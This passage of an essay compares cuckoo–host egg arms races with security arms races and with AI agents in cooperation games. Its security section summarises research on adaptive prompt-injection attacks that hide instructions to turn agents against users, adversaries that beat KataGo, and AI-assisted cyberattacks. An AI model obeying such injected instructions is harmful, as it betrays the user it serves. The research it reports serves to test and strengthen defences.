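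A cuckoo finch inherits her egg colour from one parent only, which is a disadvantage because two lineages can't combine their colours. Among the cuckoo finches that specialise in prinias, one lineage lays blue to white eggs and another lays red to white ones. Some prinias lay olive-green eggs, which require both the blue and the red pigment. Chicken breeders can get olive eggs by crossing breeds that lay blue and red ones, but crossing the two cuckoo finch lineages wouldn't produce them. Prinias show no sign of this restriction. Olive-green eggs have recently become more common among the prinias at the Zambian site, and no cuckoo finch there is known to lay them.

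The explanation fits the facts well, but it is still inferred from the absence of a forgery. Standard genetic methods can't identify the genes responsible, because females pass on almost the whole W chromosome as a block. Cuckoo finches may also need more time to evolve the forgery. *Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* mentions both possibilities in discussing why cuckoo finch eggs have simpler patterns than prinia eggs. The cuckoo finch's closest relatives lay plain white eggs, so it may have started evolving patterns later than its hosts did.

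### Lag or equilibrium?

Biologists face the same ambiguity when hosts fail to defend themselves. Many hosts accept foreign eggs, including some that look nothing like their own. According to the *evolutionary lag* hypothesis, rejection would benefit these hosts but has not yet evolved or spread. According to the *evolutionary equilibrium* hypothesis, hosts accept the eggs because rejecting them would do more harm than good.

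A simple calculation shows how acceptance could be the better policy. Let $p$ be the share of nests that parasites reach, $S$ the number of young a host saves by being a rejecter when it is parasitised, and $E$ the number it loses through mistakes when it is not. Rejection is better if

$$pS > (1-p)E, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{E}{S+E}.$$

Suppose a host that rejects suspicious eggs saves three of its young in a parasitised nest but loses 0.2 on average in any other nest. Rejection is then worthwhile if parasites reach more than about 6% of nests. If forgeries improve so that hosts catch only half of them, the saving falls to 1.5 and the threshold rises to about 12%. At a parasitism rate of 10%, hosts should then stop rejecting eggs, because they would lose more young than they saved. A counter-adaptation can therefore make a defence not worth using long before the defence stops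 working altogether.

The two hypotheses predict different things:

| | Lag | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection while parasitism continues at the same rate | Rises over the generations | Stays about the same |
| Young raised by rejecters | More than accepters | No more than accepters |
| Rejection where parasites are rare | Depends on the population's history | Lower, if hosts can adjust |

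Long-term records provide some evidence for both lag and equilibrium. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Brood parasitism and egg recognition in three bunting hosts of the cuckoos*, cite a Spanish study in which magpies' rejection of great spotted cuckoo eggs rose from zero to 10% within ten years, as lag predicts. They also cite research on great reed warblers, whose rejection of common cuckoo eggs stayed essentially the same for 70 years, as did the parasitism rate, which looks like equilibrium. The plenary paper *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* reports that hosts of the common cuckoo adjust their defences to local and temporary changes in parasitism. This also supports equilibrium, because it suggests that defence has a disadvantage which hosts avoid when they can.

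The equilibrium hypothesis has a harder time explaining why hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own, since they should be able to reject them with few mistakes. The same plenary paper calls this acceptance a puzzle and adds that accepters are more common among the American hosts of cowbirds, another group of brood parasites, than among cuckoo hosts in Europe or southern Africa. Lag would explain the difference if the American hosts have had less time to adapt, but it would also be explained if rejecting eggs harms them more.

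A single visit to a host population can't show whether egg rejection is becoming more common, has been stable for centuries, or is cycling. An observer who found magpies rejecting 10% of cuckoo eggs could be seeing any of the three. Telling them apart takes repeated measurements over many generations, or an experiment that compares the breeding success of hosts that reject and hosts that accept. Even then, the harm from rejecting eggs may be hard to see, because some parasites appear to punish hosts for it.

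An equilibrium may also depend on what happens elsewhere. Vikan, Fossøy and colleagues (2011), in *Outcomes of Brood Parasite–Host Interactions Mediated by Egg Matching*, compared two closely related finches, the brambling and the chaffinch. Bramblings rarely breed in the same place twice. Of 1,945 marked adults, researchers found only 11 again at the same breeding site, compared with 39% of marked chaffinches in Finnish Lapland. Common cuckoos match brambling eggs about equally well everywhere, including in areas without parasitism, probably because bramblings from areas without cuckoos keep mixing with those under attack, which cancels any local response. Chaffinches move less, and their egg colours have split further into two groups, as expected if hosts are evolving away from the cuckoos' mimicry.

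### Farmers and mafia

A *farming* parasite destroys a clutch that is too advanced for its own egg, so the host has to start again. A *mafia* parasite destroys the nest of a host that has rejected its egg, then returns to lay in the next one. *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance* (Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen, 2016) modelled both, along with parasites that destroy nothing, using separate replicator dynamics for parasites and hosts.

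Hosts in the model can always accept parasite eggs, always reject them, reject them until a parasite retaliates, or reject them until they lose a nest for any reason. Always rejecting is never better than giving in after retaliation. If farmers lay at least as many eggs as parasites that destroy nothing, the only strategies left to compare are farmer and mafia for parasites, and always accepting and giving in after retaliation for hosts.

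Raising a foreign chick costs the host $c_n$, rejecting an egg costs $c_r$, and building a new nest costs $c_s$. A host that rejects first always pays $c_r$, and if the parasite belongs to the mafia it later pays $c_s$ and $c_n$ as well. If $m$ is the share of parasitised hosts that have met a mafia parasite, accepting at once is better when

$$m > \frac{c_n - c_r}{c_n + c_s}.$$

Suppose that rejection does a host no harm and that building a new nest harms it as much as raising the foreign chick. Hosts should then accept at once if more than half of them face the mafia. If building a new nest does three times as much harm as raising the chick, the threshold falls to a quarter.

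The parasites' best strategy depends in turn on the hosts. A farmer's egg survives only with hosts that accept at once. A mafia parasite also succeeds with hosts that give in, but has to lay a second egg. If mafia parasites can lay three quarters as many eggs per season as farmers, they do better than farmers when fewer than half the hosts accept at once.

These incentives produce a cycle. When most parasites are farmers, hosts reject first, which favours the mafia. As the mafia spreads, hosts do better by accepting at once. Farmers then get their eggs accepted without spending effort on retaliation, so they replace the mafia. All four strategies would do equally well at one particular mixture, but that mixture is unstable, and the swings grow larger over time. If rejecting the egg is worse for hosts than raising the chick, the cycle disappears and hosts accept. Abou Chakra and colleagues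 connect the cycle with evolutionary lag and the steady state with equilibrium.

One paper concludes that if a host population accepts foreign eggs, retaliating ("mafia") parasites must be the cause. That is too strong even for the paper's own model, in which hosts also accept eggs when rejection itself greatly reduces their reproductive success. The result also holds only if mafia parasites return to the same host. In an earlier model without this assumption, hosts should always reject foreign eggs.

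Some field evidence supports retaliation. Abou Chakra and colleagues cite an experiment with brown-headed cowbirds in which warblers that accepted the parasite's eggs produced significantly more offspring than warblers that rejected them. Great spotted cuckoos also seem to retaliate against magpies, so the slow rise of rejection among Spanish magpies might reflect fear of punishment as much as lack of time. Observers still find it hard to tell a farmer from a mafia parasite because both destroy nests.

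The model sets no limit on the hosts' ability to recognise a foreign egg. The exploiters succeed because they harm hosts that reject it. Dafoe and colleagues' worry about coercion therefore applies to detection too. A fraud detector may identify every fraudster and still do little good if traders who refuse to deal with one expect their shop to be attacked.

### How the races end

Hosts sometimes appear to win. The rattling cisticola lays fairly varied eggs and is fairly good at spotting foreign ones, and cuckoo finches parasitise it elsewhere in Africa, so Spottiswoode and Stevens think it is probably a former host that won the arms race at their site. Zhang and colleagues suggest the same for three buntings in southwestern China. Between 0.45% and 4% of the nests contained a parasite's egg, yet the buntings rejected 77% to 100% of model eggs that looked unlike their own. But these buntings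 nest on the ground, so they may instead be removing conspicuous objects that could attract predators. Past victories are generally hard to prove because a host that won long ago looks much like a species that was never parasitised.

The tawny-flanked prinia is the clearest case of continued escalation, at least in the complexity of its egg patterns. Its egg colours are the best candidate for a cycle. In theory, colours should gain and lose their advantage as parasites evolve to match them, and such a cycle would produce a close match between parasite and host eggs of the same period. But forty years of eggs are too few to show a colour returning, and Abou Chakra and colleagues note that biologists still debate whether any hosts and brood parasites go through cycles.

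Some hosts tolerate the parasite and reduce the damage instead of fighting it. Carrion crows raise the chicks of great spotted cuckoos. *Brood parasites with benefits* describes a 2014 study by Canestrari and colleagues in which crow nests with a cuckoo chick were more likely to succeed than nests without one, so the crows' acceptance of the egg may not be a failure of defence.

Small clutches are not necessarily a sign that a host tolerates cuckoos, because they spread the risk of losing eggs without lowering the average loss. A bird that lays twelve eggs in a season and loses a fifth of its clutches loses 2.4 eggs on average, whether it lays three clutches of four or six clutches of two. Some biologists have suggested that superb fairy-wrens in Australia lay small clutches because they then lose fewer eggs each time a cuckoo strikes, but Medina (2017) objects that this reasoning is flawed.

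Like Dafoe and colleagues' historical argument, this record covers only survivors, so it makes the hosts' overall performance look better than it was.

### Weavers without cuckoos

The eggs of village weavers in Africa vary greatly between females, and the birds reject eggs that differ enough from their own. People brought village weavers to the Caribbean island of Hispaniola as early as the eighteenth century, and according to *The decline of an adaptation* (1989), no brood parasite lived there until the shiny cowbird arrived in the early 1970s. People also introduced village weavers to Mauritius, where no parasite mimics their eggs.

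Lahti (2006), in *Persistence of egg recognition in the absence of cuckoo brood parasitism*, compared the island weavers with populations in The Gambia and South Africa. On the islands, eggs within a clutch had become less alike, and the eggs of different females had become more alike. The island weavers also rejected fewer foreign eggs, because their eggs had lost much of the variety that made recognition effective. Once Lahti accounted for the change in the eggs, the island weavers were no worse than the African birds at recognising a foreign egg.

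Egg appearance and the ability to recognise foreign eggs may have changed at different speeds because keeping one is a greater disadvantage than keeping the other. Lahti (2008), in *Population Differentiation and Rapid Evolution of Egg Color*, found that both island populations had evolved more intensely blue-green eggs, possibly as protection from sunlight. In Africa, selection for variety may prevent eggs from evolving the colour that best suits the climate, a constraint that is absent on the islands. Recognition probably does little harm when there are few foreign eggs to judge, as long as the bird seldom mistakes its own eggs for foreign ones.

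Other birds differ in how long they keep the ability to reject foreign eggs. Zhang and colleagues note that the red-billed leiothrix, a cuckoo host that people took to Hawaii, still rejects them strongly after 150 years. Eurasian reed warblers reject fewer eggs as parasitism declines. A defence that has driven exploiters away may therefore last for centuries or weaken soon afterwards. One part of it can also decay while another still works. For example, when the shiny cowbird reached Hispaniola, the weavers there could still recognise an odd egg, but the look of their own eggs made odd ones harder to spot.

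### Where the comparison with cooperators fails

Hosts are not cooperating with cuckoos. A prinia works to raise its own offspring and would never knowingly start an exchange with a cuckoo finch. The case resembles fraud only in that one party takes, by deception, what the other meant for someone else. Brood parasitism therefore provides evidence about detection and forgery, but very little about promises, reputations or other arrangements in which both sides expect to gain.

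Hosts and parasites are also separate species. A trader can switch between honesty and fraud, but a cuckoo finch can't switch from parasite to host when parasitism no longer benefits it. Its lineage has to mimic host eggs more closely, move to another host species or die out, which probably keeps some arms races going long after a human fraudster would have given up fraud. The payoff gap and cooperators' share have no direct equivalent here, so biologists have to measure a defence by how many foreign eggs it stops and how many young the hosts raise.

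The most obvious difference is speed. The complexity of egg patterns changed by about half a percent a year, while a fraudster can change a message within minutes. But birds don't rely only on genes. Yang and Zhang note that learning and social transmission can strengthen egg rejection. In their own trials in southern China, oriental magpie-robins, which common cuckoos parasitise, rejected 49% of model eggs, while closely related shamas without parasites rejected 23%. Those trials don't show how much of the difference is due to learning. The contrast is greatest in forgery, because cuckoo finches that lay blue eggs can't get red pigment from another lineage, whereas fraudsters can buy each other's tricks and combine them.

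## Security: defences tested against attackers who know them

Security researchers can act as the exploiter themselves, whereas biologists who study forged eggs have to wait for the next generation of cuckoo finches. Before anyone relies on a defence, security researchers can study how it works, build the attack most likely to beat it, and see how much of the advantage remains. An *adaptive attacker* designs an attack in this way, after learning how the defence works.

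### Why tests against old attacks have little value

Much of the thinking about adaptive attackers comes from research on image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it so slightly that a person barely notices. Many teams proposed defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, complained that other researchers quickly found most of the evaluations of these defences wrong or incomplete. They considered tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility".

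Their main reason is that people developed the existing attacks to beat existing defences. A new defence may stop those attacks only because nobody has yet tried to beat it, just as the fraud detector caught most fraudsters in its first month.

Random testing can also miss failures that an attacker would find. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. Ordinary users will almost never encounter one, but an attacker will search for it. Carlini and colleagues therefore want testers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a small secret that is easy to replace, such as an encryption key.

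An adaptive test comes closer than a test at launch to measuring a defence's effect after exploiters adapt. But it usually covers only the exploiters' next move and not the defender's response, and the tester may not check whether the attack would be worth its cost. A defence that fails an adaptive test can therefore still be useful if beating it costs more than it earns.

By 2020, nearly all published defences of image classifiers came with some kind of adaptive test, up from almost none in 2017. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen of these defences from leading conferences and got past every one. Most added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues reported on every defence they had initially selected, so they didn't get this result by leaving out the harder targets.

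The original testers had often reused attacks that others had adapted to earlier defences. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one must be designed for a particular defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests that claim by measuring whether AI agents can break published defences on their own. If agents become good at this, it will take less effort both for defenders to test their work and for exploiters to adapt.

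Recent work on AI agents has found the same problem. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker tries to turn an agent against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones, which the attacker revises after seeing how the defended agent responds. For one model, the highest attack success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. For another, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks let through up to half of the adaptive ones, so a buyer who relied on the fixed-attack results could easily choose badly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) says that people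 mistook resistance to known attacks in such tests for resistance to attackers in general.

### Patching a Go program

Researchers trained an adversary that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in 97% of games. A robust defence should be easy to build in Go, because the best programs play far better than any human and an attacker can only make legal moves. The adversary loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering it into positions with a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. Beginners can easily learn to avoid this trap.

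Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether KataGo could learn to avoid it too. KataGo's developer had already patched the program by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The patched program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the patched program, using 8% of the computing power needed for the defence. The retrained adversary won 92% of its games with only a slight change of strategy.

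In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two newer adversaries to its training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games. One of the adversaries exploited a different weakness, KataGo's tendency to give away two stones for no reason.

They also ran nine rounds in which they trained the program to beat the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved program. Afterward, they tested the program against the final adversary and against a new one that had not been trained against any intermediate version of the program.

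These results depend heavily on how deeply a program searches. KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move, and it plays better when it examines more.

| Program | Adversary | Positions searched per move | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no patch | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, patched | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, patched again | Retrained again | 65,536 | 56% |
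| After nine rounds | Final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |

The nine rounds helped when the program searched deeply. When it searched 4,096 positions, it almost always beat the new adversary, whereas the unpatched program had lost nearly every game at that depth. With shallow searches, though, the new adversary learned to beat the defended program sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended one. Training the new adversary took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program.

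Running today's fraud detector on last year's fraudsters, as described earlier, can help tell escalation from cycling. Tseng and colleagues ran the equivalent test. With enough search, each version of the program usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversaries did well against earlier versions of the program. This looks like escalation, but the program's training data still included games from every earlier round, so it was unlikely to lose its defences against old attacks. A defender who keeps no record of past attacks could end up in a cycle instead.

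Replacing the program's neural network with a very different design didn't remove the weakness either. An adversary retrained against the new design won 78% of games.

### Why nine rounds were not enough

All the adversaries in the nine rounds used rings, but the size of the ring and the stones inside it varied. People barely notice these differences, but the program had to learn the variants more or less separately. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, KataGo's developer pointed out that the number of possible ring fights is enormous and that an adversary gains little by looking for another once it has found one that works.

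Defending against any single attack took little computing power. During the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Defence is difficult because defenders don't know which attack will come next. If researchers could generate varied attacks with much less computing power, the balance might shift towards defence, and Tseng and colleagues suggest working on that.

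*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes when repeated repair can succeed. Let $D_t$ be the set of attacks that a defence stops after round $t$, and suppose that a repair never undoes an earlier one. If the number of possible attacks is finite and the defender eventually repairs each of them, then after some round $T$ the defence stops them all. If the attacks $x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots$ never run out, the defender can repair one per round, so that

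$$D_t = \{x_1, \dots, x_t\}.$$

Every attack then stops working sooner or later, but there is always another that still works.

Removing a Go program's weaknesses could take many rounds of training, even though Go has a finite number of positions and the weaknesses must in principle run out. If the ring attack had a million variants and the defender learned a hundred from each round, the defence would need 10,000 rounds. A program that learned the general rule, as human beginners do, might need only one round.

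Tseng and colleagues hoped that training against a population of opponents might work better. The evidence so far is mixed. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained with several two-player methods, including population-based ones, were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained on its own. But a newly trained exploiter eventually beat each of them more than half the time.

*GPT-Red* (2026) reports more encouraging results from training language models to attack and defend against each other. The defenders grew more robust almost steadily on tests they hadn't trained on. But some of the attackers fell back on a narrow range of strategies, which limits what a defender can learn from them. Doing well on such tests also doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand an attacker trained against the finished version, the kind of attacker that beat the Go program.

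In another experiment, AI agents took turns writing attacks on simulated robots and defences against them (*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security*, 2026). Defences fixed particular failures, but later attacks targeted those defences, and some types of attack remained unsolved. Without defences, 30 of 40 attacks stopped the humanoid robot from completing its task. With defences, it completed the task in only 11 of the 90 runs with those attacks.

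In the other 30 runs, which used attacks that had failed against the undefended robot, the defended robot succeeded only 14 times. The defences may have caused some of these failures, perhaps by making the robot reject genuine signals, much as host birds can throw out their own eggs.

### Who gains when both sides spend more?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when attackers and defenders both get more computing power. They trained language models of many sizes on tasks such as recognising spam, then attacked the models and trained them to resist.

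The attacker had the advantage at every model size tested. When both sides doubled their spending, attacks succeeded more often, so an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's spending by less than doubling its own. For example, if the attacker's spending had to grow only as the square root of the defender's, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much.

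However, larger models were harder to attack after defensive training, and Howe and colleagues think defence might gain the advantage if that trend continues. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a later analysis of their spam data, found that larger models needed less defensive training, relative to the resources used to build them, to bring the attack success rate below 10%. No model reached that target when it was trained against a weak attack instead of a strong one.

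These results come from text classifiers, and the trend might not hold for much larger systems. Still, they are a reason not to read too much into one payoff gap measured at one level of spending, because the attacker's advantage at today's model sizes could be temporary.

### Fraud that moved and spam that stayed out

Security defences outside machine learning have been tested for longer. Fraudsters could use a copy of the magnetic stripe on older payment cards because the stripe held the same data for every purchase. A chip produces a new code each time, so a copied card doesn't work in a shop that checks the chip.

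In the United States, shops without chip readers became liable for most counterfeit card fraud in October 2015. According to the Federal Reserve's payments study, in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016. Fraud in remote purchases, where nobody checks the chip, rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion, and total card fraud increased. Online shopping was also growing, so fraudsters who changed methods probably account for only part of the rise in remote fraud.

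Britain switched earlier, mostly between 2004 and 2006, so its figures cover more of the adaptation. The British card industry reported these losses, in millions of pounds:

| | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchases | 151 | 328 | 221 |
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 610 | 341 |

Total fraud in 2008 made the chip look like a failure. Remote fraud had more than doubled, and criminals were using copies of British cards in countries that still relied on the stripe. By 2011, total fraud was about a third lower than in 2004. More countries had adopted chips by then, but banks and shops had also added a separate defence, checks on online payments, so the fall can't be credited to the chip alone.

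Fraudsters never learned to copy the chip in payment cards on a large scale, so its advantage in shops lasted. Instead, they moved to transactions the chip didn't protect. An adaptive test of the chip alone would have missed this shift, just as an evolutionarily stable strategy is stable only against the alternatives in the model. Testers need to ask where exploiters will go as well as whether they can break the defence.

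In email, exploiters are still everywhere but achieve much less. The security company Kaspersky counted 47% of all email in 2024 as spam. But Google reported in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox, and that under 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder. A company's figures about its own product deserve some caution, but most email users can confirm that the filters work fairly well.

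Sending spam is so cheap that very few messages need to succeed. In 2008, the computer scientist Chris Kanich and colleagues measured a pharmaceutical campaign from inside a working spam network. Almost 350 million messages led to 28 sales, about one for every 12.5 million. Filters explain only part of this low rate, since most people who see such an advertisement ignore it.

The share of exploiters is therefore a poor measure of what spam filters have achieved, because counting only the messages sent would make spammers seem to be keeping up with the filters.

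Howe and colleagues' spam classifiers were easier to beat than this record suggests. In their strongest tests, the attacker could see inside the classifier and try many versions of a message. A real spammer has to guess how the filter works, and the filter also uses information about the sender and how many other people received the message. A real attack also has to earn more than it costs, which laboratory tests don't measure.

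### Bug-finding tools

In the examples so far, defenders moved first, but in automated bug-finding attackers often do. The best-known method, *fuzzing*, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something goes wrong. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as the tool finds it, while a defender has to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. But a fix lasts, and wherever people install it, the attacker can no longer use the flaw. Google's free fuzzing service for open-source software had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities by May 2025.

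A simple calculation shows how such a tool could help attackers first and defenders later. Let $N$ be the number of hidden flaws in some software, $a$ the number that programmers add each year, and $r$ the rate at which people find flaws. Then

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a - rN.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 hidden flaws. Programmers add 100 a year and people find 10% a year, so the number is stable. A new tool then raises the discovery rate to 50% a year. Attackers and defenders find the same flaws at the same time, and attackers can use each flaw until a fix is installed, which takes a tenth of a year.

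| | Hidden flaws | Found per year | Found but not yet fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| When the tool arrives | 1,000 | 500 | 50 |
| After four years | 308 | 154 | 15 |
| Long-run equilibrium | 200 | 100 | 10 |

At first, the tool gives attackers five times as many openings, so a test at launch would show that it helps them. In the long run, attackers have as many openings as before, and the software has far fewer hidden flaws for the next tool to find.

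The good outcome depends on two of the assumptions. If AI also leads programmers to add five times as many flaws, the number of openings stays at 50 permanently. If organisations take twice as long to install fixes, attackers have twice as many openings at every stage.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

The number of software flaws discovered rose sharply in 2026. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that large software companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks.

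That changed within three weeks. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using AI tools that people had built to test their own defences. The agency said the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. They were also easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

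Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, adds that the security company CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. Some of these groups used older, freely available models.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, had explained in September why attackers could use AI more freely. He said that an attack either works or doesn't, which gives an automated system a clear signal to learn from. Defence has no such signal. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defensive change can shut down the system it is meant to protect, so a person has to approve it. Like the rabbit in the life-dinner principle, defenders have more to lose than attackers, but here having more to lose slows them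 down instead of helping them stay ahead.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) also predicts that AI will help attackers more than defenders under current practice. It argues that defenders should build the same offensive abilities and use them to find weaknesses before attackers do. Britain has started doing something similar. An NCSC-backed project used AI to test government systems and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical.

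In its annual report, the NCSC still expected defenders to keep a "structural advantage" because they own their systems and can monitor and change them, though it said this would take investment and clear direction. This forecast is compatible with Chismon's warning if attackers lead at first and defenders later, but nothing guarantees that order, and attackers' models will keep improving too. *ExploitGym* (2026) found that standard software defences greatly reduced AI agents' success at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, but did not stop them completely.

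Official forecasts have also become outdated quickly. The NCSC had judged that fully automated, advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027. The attacks it described in November were largely automated but not advanced, so they didn't clearly contradict the forecast. On 1 December, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency told organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet.

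Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does great damage but also clears the brush that feeds later fires. The bug-finding calculation shows the same pattern as long as programmers don't add flaws faster than before. The 2026 evidence fits this pattern, but it would look much the same if attackers had gained a permanent lead. Observers will be able to tell which is happening only after organisations have fixed most of the old flaws, when attacks will either decline or continue. Johnson reports that the mass patching itself seems to have contributed to outages in the United States.

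AI companies can affect who gets a new tool first. Anthropic runs a partnership programme, Project Glasswing, that uses its Mythos model for cybersecurity. ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up* reports that BT was the first British company to announce joining. In the bug-finding example, such a head start would let defenders fix many of the 500 flaws before attackers found them. Its value depends on how many fixes people install before attackers get a model good enough to find the same flaws.

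## AI agents under selection and against learning opponents

AI agents that bargain, trade or share work can gain from cooperating, unlike attackers and defenders of computer systems. Researchers have used games like the donation game to test whether cooperation between language models lasts. Their tests differ in how much the opponents can change. In the easiest, a model plays against fixed opponents. In a harder test, agents that earn more become more common, but no agent changes how it plays. In the hardest, the opponent learns as it plays, or researchers train it to exploit the agent it faces.

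### Fixed opponents

Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, had small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B play 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against fixed strategies taken from an experiment with people. Some strategies were generous. Others were extortionate, cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner while taking the larger share. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with extortionists, while models trained to reason step by step tended to take the immediate gain, which undermined cooperation with all partners. A short reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several reasoning models more willing to reciprocate, so one sentence in the instructions can change the result of such a test.

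AI agents' cooperation with cooperative partners may also be only a habit. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite in a game where six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe may destroy whatever the players have kept. A fair share is therefore 2 units per player per round.

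In each of 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners. The models found the best possible play in only 186 games, and in all of those it was to pay the fair share, which most of the models paid anyway. When the partners never paid, or always paid the maximum, the best play was to pay nothing, and no model did. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying large amounts even after their payments could no longer affect the outcome, so an exploiter could profit from partners like these.

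### CoopEval

Testing an agent against a fixed opponent can show that it is exploitable, but whether exploiters would take over depends on how they do against everyone else, including one another. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore had six language models play in every combination and applied replicator dynamics to the results. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, with and without reasoning. Newer models now exist, including Claude Opus 5.5, which appears in an experiment below.

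The models played four social dilemmas, with instructions to maximise their own points. Two were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game about contributing to a public good. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers can each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price. Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four arrangements that might support cooperation:

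- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. A second version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a mediator with published rules, such as cooperating only if everyone has done the same.
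- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The donation game shows why such arrangements can work. Suppose a contract makes an exploiter pay a cooperating partner 0.6. Exploiting a cooperator then earns 0.9 instead of 1.5, less than the 1 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with an exploiter earns 0.1, more than the 0 from exploiting in return, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. In the repeated game without a contract, exploiting a partner who never forgives gains 0.5 once but loses 1 in every later round, and there are four later rounds on average.

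Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each arrangement. But universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the theory doesn't determine which one real models will reach. The models also had to propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

The table gives the average payoff over the four games, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

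| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After 1,000 steps of replicator dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | no score |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | no score |

With no arrangement to support cooperation, selection removed what little there was. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection brought the population almost to full cooperation. It also shrank the lead of contracts over repetition from 0.21 to less than 0.01. Someone who judged by the first column might therefore build a system for enforcing contracts where letting the same partners meet again would have done as well.

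GPT-4o's results help explain why selection worked in opposite directions. With no arrangement, it was the only model that still cooperated about half the time in most of the games, and the others profited from it until selection removed it. With a mediator available, it often failed to hand over its decision, sometimes to "stay unpredictable", and earned 0.24 while both versions of Gemini earned more than 0.85. Selection removed it again, this time because it was bad at cooperating. Much of the rise in the second column comes from removing models that handled the arrangements badly.

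A model's early success could also mislead buyers. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B earned the second-highest payoff when all six models were equally common, but the second-lowest after selection. Its own play stayed the same, but selection had changed the mix of models it faced, which is another example of frequency dependence.

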